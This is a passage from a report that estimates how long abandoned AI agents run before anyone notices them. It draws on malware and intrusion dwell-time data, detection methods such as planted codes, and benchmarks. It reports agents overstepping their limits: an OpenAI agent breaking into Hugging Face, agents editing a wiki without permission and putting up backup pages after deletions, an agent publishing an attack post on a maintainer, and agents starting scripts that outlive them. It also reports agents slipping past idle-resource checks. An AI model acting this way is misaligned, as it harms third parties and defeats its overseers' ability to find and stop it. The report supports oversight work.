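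Privacy protections make an abandoned agent less likely to be noticed. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system in China in which no business learns who is behind an agent, and only a lawfully authorized authority can find out. That could work well for crimes, but someone who keeps getting pointless reminders from an abandoned agent would first have to interest an authority in them, and would probably give up.

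An identifier also has to lead to somebody who is still there. If it names an employee who has left, the complaint may go to a mailbox nobody checks. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching accountability to roles chosen in advance, because a role can pass to a new person. They also recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier and logging everything it does. An investigator could use those records to work out quickly which of 50 identical agents sent a message, but the records don't make an agent more likely to be noticed until somebody reads them.

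Chocron and colleagues' approach is to plant a distinctive code for the agent to read, which doesn't require agents to carry identifiers. The model vendor then has to search only a short stretch of its logs. This is meant as a shortcut, because investigators can already trace an agent through platform records, payments and legal process, but each case takes a separate investigation across several organizations.

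When a planted code reached the model, the search always found it. Agents often strip or summarize a web page before the model sees it, so a code may not get through. The best-placed visible codes still reached the model more than 60 percent of the time when a language model extracted the page's content first. For operators who deliberately rewrite incoming text, the researchers hid the signal in the content's meaning and style. When nobody rewrote the text, the search found 96.4 percent of conversations marked this way and wrongly matched 1.5 percent of unmarked ones, or about 150 false matches if 10,000 conversations were active. General rephrasing cut the share of marked conversations found to 83.1 percent, and rewriting aimed at the kinds of signal the researchers used cut it to 19.2 percent.

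An abandoned agent should be one of the easier cases because its operator isn't rewriting anything to avoid detection. A simple code should be enough, and if the agent checks the same page every morning, it is easy to leave the code there. But the method works only for models that a vendor hosts, and an authority must first think the case worth pursuing. If the vendor then sends the account holder a warning, it will achieve nothing if nobody reads it, whereas suspending the account would cut the agent off from its model.

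### Why activity might shorten the time

An active agent encounters more people, costs more to run and may harm someone. Intruders in company networks are a useful test because they are active, unwanted and often harmful. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's security investigators, found that the median time an intruder was present before discovery ("dwell time") was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. That is far less than the six months a server must be idle before it counts as comatose.

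Mandiant found that 52 percent of organizations first detected the intrusion themselves, 34 percent heard about it from an outside party, and 14 percent heard from the attackers. According to longform.social, intrusions that outsiders reported went undetected for a median of 25 days, compared with nine days for those found internally.

But companies pay people to look for intruders and rarely pay anyone to look for abandoned agents. An abandoned agent has valid credentials and does work somebody once approved. It has more in common with North Korean IT workers who get hired under false identities and then do ordinary jobs. For those cases and cyber espionage, Endigest, a service that publishes AI-written summaries, gives a dwell time of 122 days. All these figures leave out intrusions that nobody discovered. The comparison suggests that people would quickly notice agents that break things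 or set off alarms, but would take much longer to notice agents that behave like staff.

Rising costs expose an agent only if the increase is large enough for someone to care. A hypothetical agent that costs $5 a day would add $150 to a monthly cloud bill. That is 0.15 percent of a $100,000 bill, and the next month's bill would look the same. If an agent stuck in a loop spends $5,000 a day, someone will probably call about it within the week. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 12 give little warning before that point because they have no usage monitoring or notify users only when they hit a limit.

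Harm gives the victim a strong reason to complain, but the victim may not know whom to complain to. According to Chocron and colleagues, when an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the attack's source became clear only when the two companies' investigations connected.

### Why activity might hide an agent

Searches for waste usually look for low use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, classifies a virtual machine as idle if, over 14 days, its processor never reaches 5 percent of capacity and its network traffic stays under 5 megabytes a day. An agent that does one demanding job in those two weeks would keep its machine from being classified as idle. In June, AWS (2026) extended its idle search to six more types of resource, including several kinds of database, but it still judges them by how much customers use them.

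Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* is a partial answer to this objection. It flags little-used projects, which are containers for a customer's cloud resources, for review or deletion. It also flags busy projects whose owners have all left the company or been inactive on the project for 90 days, and recommends a new owner for them. A busy abandoned agent could therefore be noticed because of its activity.

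Some abandoned agents would still go unnoticed. Google Cloud recommends deleting a project only if nobody has used its OAuth tokens, a common kind of access key, in the past 180 days. An abandoned agent that did very little but used such a token every few months could be too inactive to be listed as busy and too active to be recommended for deletion. An agent running under its owner's personal account might also make the owner look active. Somebody still has to read the recommendation and assign an owner who will look at the agent. So the claim that busy agents escape searches holds where companies check only for low use, but is much weaker where they check for missing owners.

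An abandoned agent can also go unnoticed because its work looks wanted. Recipients assume that someone is in charge, as they would with a newsletter or an invoice. Most agent products don't disclose by default that they are AI, so many recipients won't suspect that a machine is involved. This works best for routine output that stays correct without supervision, such as a daily sales total. If the output goes out of date, as when an agent keeps offering last year's prices, it will look odder every month, so the agent's complaint hazard should rise with time.

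An agent's income may also cover its bills. Hu and Fangting describe agents on a blockchain that freeze when their wallets can't pay for the next transaction and start again if anyone adds money, even decades later. Such an agent doesn't need a payer who might ask questions. Few agents are in that position, though. In an ordinary company, the income would go through the accounts, where unexplained income can attract as much attention as an unexplained cost. Income therefore helps an agent go unnoticed mainly if it controls its own money, and perhaps if its gains and costs are too small to stand out in a larger budget.

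#### Which effect is larger

These arguments concern different terms in the sum, so both can be true of the same agent. The invented hazards from the start of this section illustrate the trade-off. A quiet agent attracts no complaints or platform checks, which leaves hazards of 0.002 per day from bills, 0.001 from security monitoring and 0.004 from internal reviews. Its mean time to notice is 1/0.007, or about 143 days.

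Now suppose the agent sends 20 messages a day, and the internal reviews miss it because they look only for idle machines. Its daily chance of being noticed drops by 0.004 without the reviews, but rises by 0.001 from platform checks and by whatever the complaints add. With one effective report per 1,000 messages, the total is 0.024 and the mean time to notice falls to 42 days. With one per 10,000, the total is 0.006 and the mean rises to 167 days. The mean stays the same at about one effective report per 6,700 messages.

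The calculation assumes that the other hazards stay the same when the reviews stop working, but they might not. For instance, a security team that relies on the review list would also become less likely to find the agent.

### Four kinds of agent

The balance depends on what the agent does and who sees it:

| Agent | Who sees its actions | Likeliest way to be noticed | Effect of activity on time to notice |
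|---|---|---|---|
| Silent scheduled task | Almost nobody | A review of machines, accounts or keys | Small, but can lengthen it by hiding the machine from idle searches |
| Internal assistant | Colleagues | A colleague wants something changed | Usually shortens it |
| Agent that messages strangers | Recipients and platforms | A complaint that reaches the company | Shortens it at high volume or with odd messages; may lengthen it otherwise |
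| Agent that trades or spends | Payers, banks and trading partners | A loss or an unexpected charge | Shortens it if the agent loses money; may lengthen it if the agent pays its way |

A silent scheduled task, such as one that copies files every night, is the kind of agent most like a comatose server. Nobody outside the company sees it, so nearly all of its chance of being noticed comes from bills, security monitoring and reviews. Good records matter most for this kind of agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording each agent's owner, operator, purpose and permitted tools before it starts, and approving it again whenever its tools change. An abandoned task whose tools never change would never trigger a new approval, so the company would also need reviews on fixed dates. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a formal exit process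 for agents, much like the one for departing employees, that removes all their access rights, but someone has to realize that an agent should be retired before that process can begin.

An abandoned internal assistant is easier to notice than any other type of agent because the people who see its mistakes work for the company that can stop it. If it answers 20 questions a day and one answer in 500 leads a colleague to ask who maintains it, the mean time to notice through such questions alone is 25 days. These inputs are invented too, but a colleague's question should be far more likely than a stranger's complaint to reach someone who can act. The risk is that the assistant works well enough that nobody asks. If a colleague starts checking and correcting its answers, that colleague is now its informal operator, and the assistant is no longer abandoned.

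An agent that messages strangers can be noticed quickly even if few of its messages lead to an effective report, as long as it sends enough of them. At one effective report per 10,000 messages, the mean time to be noticed through complaints alone is 500 days for an agent that sends 20 messages a day and five days for one that sends 2,000. Platforms are also more likely to catch the second agent, although they may only hide its messages. Agents are most likely to go unnoticed for long if they send a few plausible messages a day to people who have little reason to answer.

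An agent that trades or spends may run out of money and stop before anyone notices it. Suppose it has $1,000 in a prepaid account and loses $50 a day. The money runs out after 20 days, and if nobody was watching the balance, the agent's time to notice is censored at 20 days. If it used a company credit card instead, the losses would continue until someone questioned the statement or the card reached its limit. An agent that roughly breaks even would neither run out of money nor build up large losses, so it could keep trading until an auditor, a bank or a trading partner asked who was responsible for it.

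## Older software that kept acting after its owners left

Invented hazards can show how bills, complaints and reviews add up, but estimating the actual hazards requires records of programs that kept acting after the people who started them had left. A group of past cases used as the basis for an estimate is called a reference class.

Most of the good records concern malicious software, because security researchers count it and sometimes follow it for years. An AI agent's operator both started the agent and can shut it down. With malicious software, the attacker who started it has since lost control of it or lost interest, and the computer's owner, who could remove it, usually never knew it was there.

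### Conficker's slow decline

Conficker is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It began spreading through Windows machines in November 2008. During 2009, security companies and internet authorities took over most of the web addresses that infected machines checked for instructions, which cut the worm off from its makers. The machines kept contacting those addresses every day, and the servers now behind the addresses (a "sinkhole") logged the connections. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how fast the infections disappeared.

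The logs recorded internet addresses, which are a poor proxy for the number of machines. A German household's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could stay the same for months, so a count over a whole week would have greatly overstated the number of German machines. The researchers therefore counted the addresses they saw in an average hour. This misses machines that were switched off at the time but doesn't distort the rate of decline.

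Infections peaked around the end of 2010. After that, in nearly all of the 62 countries studied, they followed the curve

infections(t) = H × exp(−γ(t − t₀)),

where H is the number at the peak, t₀ is the date of the peak and γ is the rate of decline per week. The median γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by 37 percent a year. Six years after the makers lost control, nearly a million machines were still infected.

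This is the same curve as S(t) in the hazard calculations, with a constant hazard. If the decline came only from infections ending, the mean time an infection had left to run was 1/γ:

| Country | Decline per year | Mean time remaining | Still infected after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 23% | 3.8 years | 88% |
| Median | 37% | 2.1 years | 79% |
| Fast | 50% | 1.4 years | 71% |

The median works out to a hazard of about 0.0013 per day. The invented agent with five ways of being noticed had a hazard nearly eight times as high.

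These figures avoid two of the problems with the server audits. The logs recorded the decline of a whole population over almost four years, so durations can be estimated without guessing the rate at which new cases appeared. Unlike the audits, the figures also have no six-month minimum that would exclude short cases.

When some owners clean their machines sooner than others, the cleanup rate among the machines still infected should fall over time, because the quicker owners' machines drop out first. Asghari and colleagues found little sign of this with Conficker, possibly because the more careful owners had already cleaned their machines before infections peaked.

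The two-year figure is too long because Conficker was still spreading while it declined, so the curve shows removals minus new infections. If new infections added 0.5 percent a week to the total, owners would have to remove 1.4 percent a week to produce the observed decline, and the mean infection would last 71 weeks instead of 111. The study gives no separate figure for new infections, but two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

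An infection could also end without anyone noticing it. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the versions of Windows it infected, so much of the decline may have come from people throwing away old computers. In those cases the two years measure how long the infection ran, and the time to notice is censored because the owner never found out.

The same two providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centers to pass warnings to internet providers and help people clean their machines, but the researchers found no evidence that infections declined faster there. Participants in the German and Dutch programs said they had sent the Conficker data to the providers. The providers may have decided that contacting customers about a worm that no one controlled was not worth the cost.

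That is a discouraging precedent for abandoned agents, since a provider or platform could reason the same way about an agent that does little harm. But Conficker also had advantages over an ordinary agent, which doesn't try to stay hidden and runs up its own bill. Conficker blocked security software that might have removed it, and it ran on electricity and an internet connection that the household was paying for anyway.

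### When the program outlives each copy

For worms that go on spreading, the age of the outbreak says little about how long any one infection lasts.

PlugX is a remote-control program that attackers have used for more than 15 years. One group built a version that spreads on USB flash drives, and many of the infected machines contacted a single internet address for commands. In September 2023, two researchers at the security company Sekoia acquired that address for $7 and logged the machines that contacted it. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, counted between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses a day, and more than 2.5 million over six months. The six-month total doesn't show how many machines were infected, because one machine whose address changed daily would be counted about 180 times.

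The attackers compiled this version of the worm in July 2020, more than three years before Sekoia took over the address. Its age doesn't show how long it went unnoticed. Aimé and Meslay put a question mark on their timeline beside the period when the attackers' server was running, so the date of abandonment is uncertain. The worm also kept copying itself onto flash drives, so a machine that contacted the address in 2024 might have been infected only a week earlier.

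The clean-up gives a better measurement, which is how long a program can keep running after an outsider has found it. The FBI got its first warrant to delete PlugX from American computers in August 2024, eleven months after Sekoia took over the address. By the time the last warrant expired in January 2025, the FBI had removed the program from about 4,258 computers and networks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the owners were "typically unaware of the infection". The FBI then notified them through internet providers, so many presumably learned of the program only after it was gone.

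Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for Sekoia's logs, 22 expressed interest in removing PlugX remotely, and ten did so. The campaign reached 5,539 internet addresses. Sekoia could have cleaned a machine with one reply, but it needed legal authority to alter other people's computers. A model provider needs no warrant to suspend a customer's account, so an agent that depends on a commercial model would probably be stopped with less delay. The delay may be closer to PlugX's for an agent that runs entirely on its owner's hardware.

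The botnet Mozi, a network of infected devices such as routers and video recorders, shows much more clearly that copies of a program can stay active after an attempt to shut it down. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update meant to do that. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found about 12,500 infected devices a day during ten months of 2025, roughly as many as earlier researchers had counted in 2019 and 2022. It found no new versions or instructions, which suggests that nobody is running the botnet.

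Yet half of the infections lasted less than 10.5 hours, and the mean was 49 hours. The number of infected devices stays level because Mozi infects new devices about as fast as it loses old ones. That number equals the daily number of new infections times their mean duration in days, so 12,500 devices and a mean of two days imply about 6,000 new infections a day. This is an upper estimate because a day's count also includes devices whose infections began and ended that day.

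The short lifetimes don't mean owners notice quickly, either. Mohammed and colleagues identified each infection by a code it receives at the start, so a device that recovers and catches Mozi again counts as a new case. The same router could therefore be infected for most of a year and appear in the data as dozens of brief episodes.

Measuring each run of an abandoned agent separately could understate how long it has gone unattended. Suppose a scheduler starts a forgotten agent every morning and the agent exits when its task is done. After a year, a session log would show several hundred ten-minute runs, although the job has gone unattended the whole time. If the agent crashes and a supervising program restarts it under a new identifier, even a careful inventory might list it as new. The duration has to be measured from when the operator left, across every restart.

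The researchers found 83 Mozi devices that were active when they started mapping the network and stayed active until they finished roughly four months later, so the devices' full lifetimes are unknown. These were 0.02 percent of all the devices, but 71 percent of the others had one of them in their contact lists at some point. Removing these few long-lived devices might weaken the network considerably.

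### Machines that answer when someone calls

Some surveys detect software only by whether it responds when contacted, which makes it hard to tell a forgotten machine from one in daily use.

A backdoor is a hidden way into a computer that an intruder leaves for later. Many ready-made backdoors that intruders download contain a second, secret one, which reports each installation to the tool's author. Some of these authors let the web domains that received the reports expire. The security company watchTowr bought more than 40 of these domains and logged the incoming reports. watchTowr's *Backdooring Your Backdoors* counted over 4,000 live backdoors, including one on the website of Nigeria's Federal High Court. One type of backdoor accounted for more than 3,900 of the compromised domains.

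Only the domains that the 4,000 backdoors reported to had certainly been abandoned. The backdoors themselves may still have been in use, since most of the reports were sent when somebody opened a backdoor's page in a web browser. A backdoor that everyone had forgotten would have sent nothing, so the count is biased toward those that an intruder was still using. An audit of idle servers has the opposite bias, because it finds only the machines that nobody uses.

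The study also gives no durations. The "2008" in one tool's name doesn't show how long it had been installed, because an intruder can put an old tool on a new website. The study does show that a program can change hands without its first owner knowing. Anyone who bought those domains could have taken over the compromised sites, so watchTowr gave the domains to the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation for safekeeping. An abandoned agent that takes instructions from an expired web address could get a new operator in the same way. It would then no longer be abandoned, but nobody at the company that set it up would have noticed the change.

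Exposed AI models are technologically closer to agents. Ollama is free software for running language models on one's own computer. It normally accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for such exposed machines over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries. Nearly half advertised that their models could use tools.

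The scans followed machines over time, and the differences between them were large:

| How often the scans found a machine | Share of machines | Share of all observations |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 36% | less than 1% |
| 2 to 100 times | about 51% | about 23% |
| More than 100 times | 13% | about 76% |

This is length bias in real data, though less extreme than in the invented example of abandoned machines.

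The number of sightings can't be used to work out how long a machine ran. A machine that appeared once may have run for only an hour, or its owner may have closed public access the next day and kept using it in private. Its address may also have changed, so that it was counted as a new machine. SentinelLABS doesn't publish the dates when each machine first and last appeared, which would at least give a minimum duration.

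The scans also do not show whether anyone was attending to the machines. SentinelLABS takes persistence as a sign that machines are useful to their operators, and points to about 5,000 capable ones that were reachable 87 percent of the time on average. That is a reasonable guess, but a computer left on and forgotten after a weekend project would look the same from outside. Finding the owners to ask would often be difficult. Depending on the method, 16 to 19 percent of the machines could not even be assigned to a type of network, such as a cloud company or a home internet provider.

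### Intrusions that somebody found

Records of break-ins give both start and end dates, which the surveys of exposed machines do not. Mandiant reports a median duration of 14 days for all intrusions and 122 days for espionage and false IT workers. It reports an average of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders place on equipment that ordinary security software doesn't cover.

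Mandiant counts each intrusion once, when somebody discovers it, which avoids the extra weight that a snapshot gives to long intrusions. But its figures leave out intrusions that nobody discovered and those that companies handled without hiring Mandiant. If a quarter of espionage cases ended with the spies leaving unseen, the 122-day figure would describe only the other three quarters.

Counting cases at discovery also makes durations look short when the number of new cases is growing. Suppose half of all abandoned agents go unnoticed for one month and half for 13 months, and companies abandon twice as many each month as they did a year earlier. The agents discovered this month are the short cases abandoned last month and the long cases abandoned a year before that. Because companies abandoned half as many agents in the earlier month, long cases make up a third of the discoveries instead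 of half. AI agents came into use recently enough that any early collection of discovered cases will have this problem.

The 14-day median also includes ransomware cases, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money. The attackers themselves told the victim in 44 percent of these cases, since they have to make contact to get paid. An abandoned agent has no such reason to reveal itself, so the espionage and IT worker figures are a better starting point than the overall median.

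Even those figures should underestimate how long agents go unnoticed, because hardly anyone is paid to look for them. But spies and false employees try to avoid discovery, which should make the figures an overestimate. For an agent that does routine work, the lack of anyone looking probably matters more.

Mandiant also warns that companies commonly keep their logs for only 90 days. After a 393-day intrusion, the records of how it began are long gone. A company that discovers an abandoned agent may have the same difficulty. Its logs could show that nobody had checked the agent in the past three months, but not whether the last person who did so left four months ago or two years ago.

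### Seven quiet years and 45 minutes of trading

By contrast, the trading firm Knight Capital had a defective function in its order router that did nothing visible for seven years. According to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error*, Knight made the function defective in 2005 by moving a section of the router's code. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, nobody was meant to use the function anymore, but Knight left it in place.

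In late July 2012 Knight made a mistake while installing new code on the same router. When the market opened on August 1, customer orders triggered the old function, which couldn't detect when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. In 45 minutes the router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million.

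Knight's losses gave it an unusually strong reason to investigate. It clearly owned the router, and its staff were at work watching the market that morning. If the same losses had been spread in small amounts across thousands of strangers, each would have had to work out what was happening and whom to call.

Knight Capital is often a story about speed, but for estimating how long something goes unnoticed, the seven years matter more than the 45 minutes. A neglected program that behaves well until something around it changes has a time to notice with two parts:

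time to notice = wait until the first obvious failure + time to react.

If an agent has one obvious failure every two years on average, and nothing else would expose it, people will take about two years on average to notice it, whether they react to the failure in an hour or a day. Reacting quickly limits the damage but does little to shorten the period of neglect.

The old function wasn't running during those years, so it wasn't an abandoned agent. A closer example is an agent that runs every night to check whether a price has crossed some limit, when the price has not yet done so. Its model calls leave a record of small charges, but it affects no one until the price crosses the limit. Then it places an order that its operator, who left two years ago, might have decided against.

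### Which comparison suits which agent

The cases differ most in how much other people could see, who bore the cost and whether anyone could find the owner:

| Reference class | Visibility | Cost to others | Clarity of ownership | Observed duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker infections | Low for the computer's owner | Low after its makers lost control | Computer's owner known to the internet provider, but often unaware | Mean of about 2 years, if no new infections |
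| PlugX infections | Low for the computer's owner | Low unless someone takes control | Same as for Conficker | Worm active more than 3 years after its creation; no lifetimes |
| Mozi infections | High for anyone monitoring internet traffic | Attacks on other devices | Device's owner hard to identify | Median of 10 hours per infection; more than 2 years for the network |
| Old backdoors | Almost none until someone opens one | High if someone uses one | Website's owner clear, intruder unknown | Not measured |
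| Exposed Ollama machines | High for anyone who scans | Low unless misused | Often unclear | 36% seen once, 13% more than 100 times in 293 days |
| Discovered intrusions | Low, by design | Often high | Victim clear, intruder often not | Median of 14 days; 122 for espionage and false IT workers |
| Knight Capital's old code | None, then extreme | Heavy losses, mainly for Knight itself | Clear | 7 years inactive, 45 minutes active |

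Conficker is the best match for a silent scheduled task, such as an agent that copies files every night. Both run in the background, do their owners no obvious harm and may stop only when somebody replaces the machine. Two years is probably too long an estimate for most company agents, because keys expire and finance departments query bills. It is more plausible if the keys never expire and the charges are hard to notice in a large cloud account.

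The closest match for an internal assistant is the North Korean IT workers, whose colleagues have no particular reason to doubt them. But those workers lie about who they are, while a colleague who wonders who runs the assistant can ask around. So the 122-day median is more likely to be too long than too short, provided the assistant makes mistakes that people care about.

None of the classes closely matches an agent that messages strangers. Mozi constantly contacts strangers, but most of them are devices such as routers, which don't complain. The nearest figure is perhaps the 25-day median for intrusions that outsiders reported, but those outsiders had found evidence of a break-in. Someone who receives one pointless email has much less reason to pursue it, so 25 days looks much too short for an agent that sends only a few plausible messages a day.

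If an agent that trades or spends money starts causing its operator large losses, somebody will probably stop it that day, as at Knight Capital, though the losses may not start for years. If it roughly breaks even, it may never be stopped, and the longer intrusions are a better guide. The 393-day average for BRICKSTORM includes only cases that somebody eventually found, so it shows that such durations are possible but not how common they are.

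An agent that runs on its owner's computer with a free model resembles both the exposed Ollama machines and the computers infected with Conficker. As with the Ollama machines, the owner gets no monthly bill for the model and no provider can suspend the account, which removes two of the most likely ways for an abandoned agent to stop. The agent still uses a little electricity, and somebody will replace the machine one day, much like a computer with Conficker. Until someone publishes lifetimes for the Ollama machines, Conficker's slow decline is the better guide to how long such an agent might run.

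## What has been observed of AI agents left unattended

The Conficker worm could last for years because it needed little more than a running computer. An AI agent also needs a model, keys and money, any of which it can lose within a week of its operator leaving, and it has to keep choosing sensible next steps with nobody to correct it.

### What ends a run

Running out of money is the most obvious way for an agent to stop, but an owner can set the account to refill automatically. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio. Whenever the agent's balance reached zero, the account charged Jenkins's card another $1,000. The agent spent about $1,000 over a weekend before Jenkins found out. With automatic refills, an abandoned agent can keep spending until the card expires or someone cancels it. If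 cards last four years and people abandon agents at random points in that time, the average card has two years left.

Keys can run out sooner, though the Arrakis audit found that nearly a fifth of agents used ones that never expire.

An agent can also stop because its model becomes unavailable. Companies retire old models, and an agent tied to one of them fails at its next call unless its software switches to another. Advance notice is little use to an abandoned agent, and sometimes there is hardly any. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, went offline on June 12 because of US export controls, and was due back around July 1. An agent that could use only that model would have been idle for almost three weeks. It would then have restarted by itself if its scheduler had kept trying, so an agent that has gone silent hasn't necessarily stopped for good.

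Software faults may well stop more agents than any of these. *Agents of Chaos* ran its agents on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging services. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, and it can also start tasks at set times. During the two-week study in early 2026, these scheduled tasks often failed to start, and a person usually had to notice the failure and restart the job. The agents also tended to ask their owners for instructions, and one did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. If their owners had abandoned them, many would probably have stopped to wait for an answer. An update during the study fixed some of the faults, but the agents still took little initiative.

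When the wake-ups do work, the user may not notice them. If nothing on the checklist needs attention, the agent replies with a short code that OpenClaw hides from the user. An abandoned agent with an empty checklist could wake 48 times a day for a year, about 17,500 times, without showing anyone a message, though someone would still have to pay for the model calls.

Agents stuck in a loop are likely to run longer when the loop is cheap. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to keep answering each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for models. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that comes to 60 cents, which a finance department is unlikely to query. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes an accounting agent that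 kept trying to fix a corrupted value. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions before anyone caught it.

Scripts that an agent starts can also outlast the agent. When a researcher asked Ash to watch a file for changes, it started two background scripts with no instruction to stop, then reported that the setup was complete. Simple scripts like these don't need a model, so they could keep running as ordinary forgotten software after the agent's credit had run out.

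### Whether agents stay on task

An agent could lose track of its job even if it still has money and working software. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by the AI testing company Andon Labs, was an early attempt to measure this. It put a model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a long run, roughly two thousand messages according to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a later test of the same kind. Each task was simple, but performance often got worse over time. According to The Decoder, every model had runs that went wrong. Typically, an agent wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, then got stuck in a loop or abandoned the task, and rarely recovered.

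Those models are now old, and newer ones last longer. *Vending-Bench 2* covers a simulated year and takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests listed on an Andon Labs slide published by AI Engineer (2026). In a competitive version, three models ran rival machines for a simulated year without human supervision. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 a year in the version without rivals. The conditions differ, but the figures suggest that an agent can keep the business running for a year while making much less profit than a skilled person would.

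Agents can also become less active over time. *MerchantBench* (2026) had eight models run an online shop for 365 simulated days, in 48 runs altogether. The best setup reached only 27.3 percent of the human participants' average final assets. *MerchantBench* reports that agents may gradually stop acting, attend to less and less of the business, or fail to respond to delayed feedback. Such an agent would still be running, but it would do less each month and give people fewer reasons to complain, so it would slowly become more like a comatose server.

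*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gave each of five models 20 simulated vending machines to manage for 180 days. Four of the five did worse than a simple program that ordered stock by fixed rules. The models included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol but none of Anthropic's stronger Fable models. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, so the best current agents may do better.

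In *AutoVend*, the agent starts with 40,000 yuan and pays 80 yuan a day in rent for its 20 machines. If it did nothing except end each day, rent would take 14,400 yuan over the 180 days. At that rate, the starting cash would last 500 days. A real business with savings could likewise keep an idle agent going for a long time.

All these tests leave out most of the events that end real runs. In *AutoVend*, the next day begins only when the agent ends the current one, so the agent can't miss a day because its server crashed. No payment card expires during a simulated year, and nobody retires the model. The tests show whether a model can keep doing a job if everything around it keeps working.

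Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. But the company had oversight systems for them, so the machines don't show how long an agent would last on its own.

### When strangers notice

Since April 2025 the nonprofit Sage has run AI Village, a project in which several agents work towards shared goals for hours a day while anyone can watch their screens online. On December 25 the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, according to It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. One went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and replied with a furious public post. After Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum also complained, the agents switched to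 building a service that people could choose to join.

If "hundreds" means 300, these three complaints amount to one per 100 emails. That is ten times the rate in the invented example of an agent that messages strangers, which has one effective report per 1,000 acts. The true rate could be higher, because others may have complained privately. But the recipients were well-known people whose complaints attract attention, and they had somebody to complain to. Gizmodo reports that Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, answered the criticism publicly. Customers who receive a pointless reminder from an abandoned agent have neither that public attention nor anybody to complain to.

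Recipients can sometimes recognize an agent by its habits. The blogger behind AI Weirdness noticed one that sent six emails within a minute. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) criticized an experiment in which an agent often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change orders it had got wrong. A supplier who gets enough of these emails will probably phone the customer, which could expose an abandoned agent if a person answers.

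In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. He explained in a post, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), that the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in every change. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh. Outsiders could easily tell it was an agent. Willison (2026) pointed to its obviously AI-generated code and the crustacean emoji in its profile, a running joke among OpenClaw users.

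It was much harder to tell whether anyone was in charge. Longterm Wiki's summary of Shambaugh's later posts says the agent's account stayed active for a time while no operator came forward. Another summary on Longterm Wiki reports that the agent did have an operator, who had neither requested the attack nor read it before publication, and who let the agent run for six more days afterwards. The agent used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent also apologized, but an agent can write an apology without human involvement.

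The six days show that an agent can keep running for most of a week during a public scandal. They don't measure how long an abandoned agent goes unnoticed, because the operator had never left. Shambaugh could not have told an operator who chose to say nothing from one who had left.

People can also wrongly conclude that agents are running by themselves. In an earlier incident in *Agents of Chaos*, an owner thought two agents were stuck in an endless conversation and shut one down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. Other agents are not reliable observers either. When an agent called Flux started treating its own messages as those of a second copy of itself and posting its source code, another agent, Ash, described the error correctly but did nothing to stop it. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

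The case with the clearest dates involves OpenAI's agents, which wrote to a public wiki without permission. According to SiliconANGLE, they first succeeded on May 24, 2026. A moderator noticed the edits in June and began deleting them, and the agents put up backup pages. On June 21 someone using OpenAI's office network in San Francisco began looking through the site, and the editing stopped the next day.

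The moderator therefore noticed at least eight days after the first edit, and the agents kept editing for 29 days. The moderator could delete pages but couldn't stop the programs that were writing them. Once people at OpenAI were looking at the wiki, the editing ended within about a day, so most of the delay probably came before anyone who could stop the agents knew about them.

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the incident misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what people intended, and that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting such cases. It added that it was still notifying affected parties. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by October, and that its investigation covers 50 petabytes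 of data and costs $500,000 a day. Some of those organizations presumably did not know that an agent had touched their systems until OpenAI told them.

### Alarms and audits

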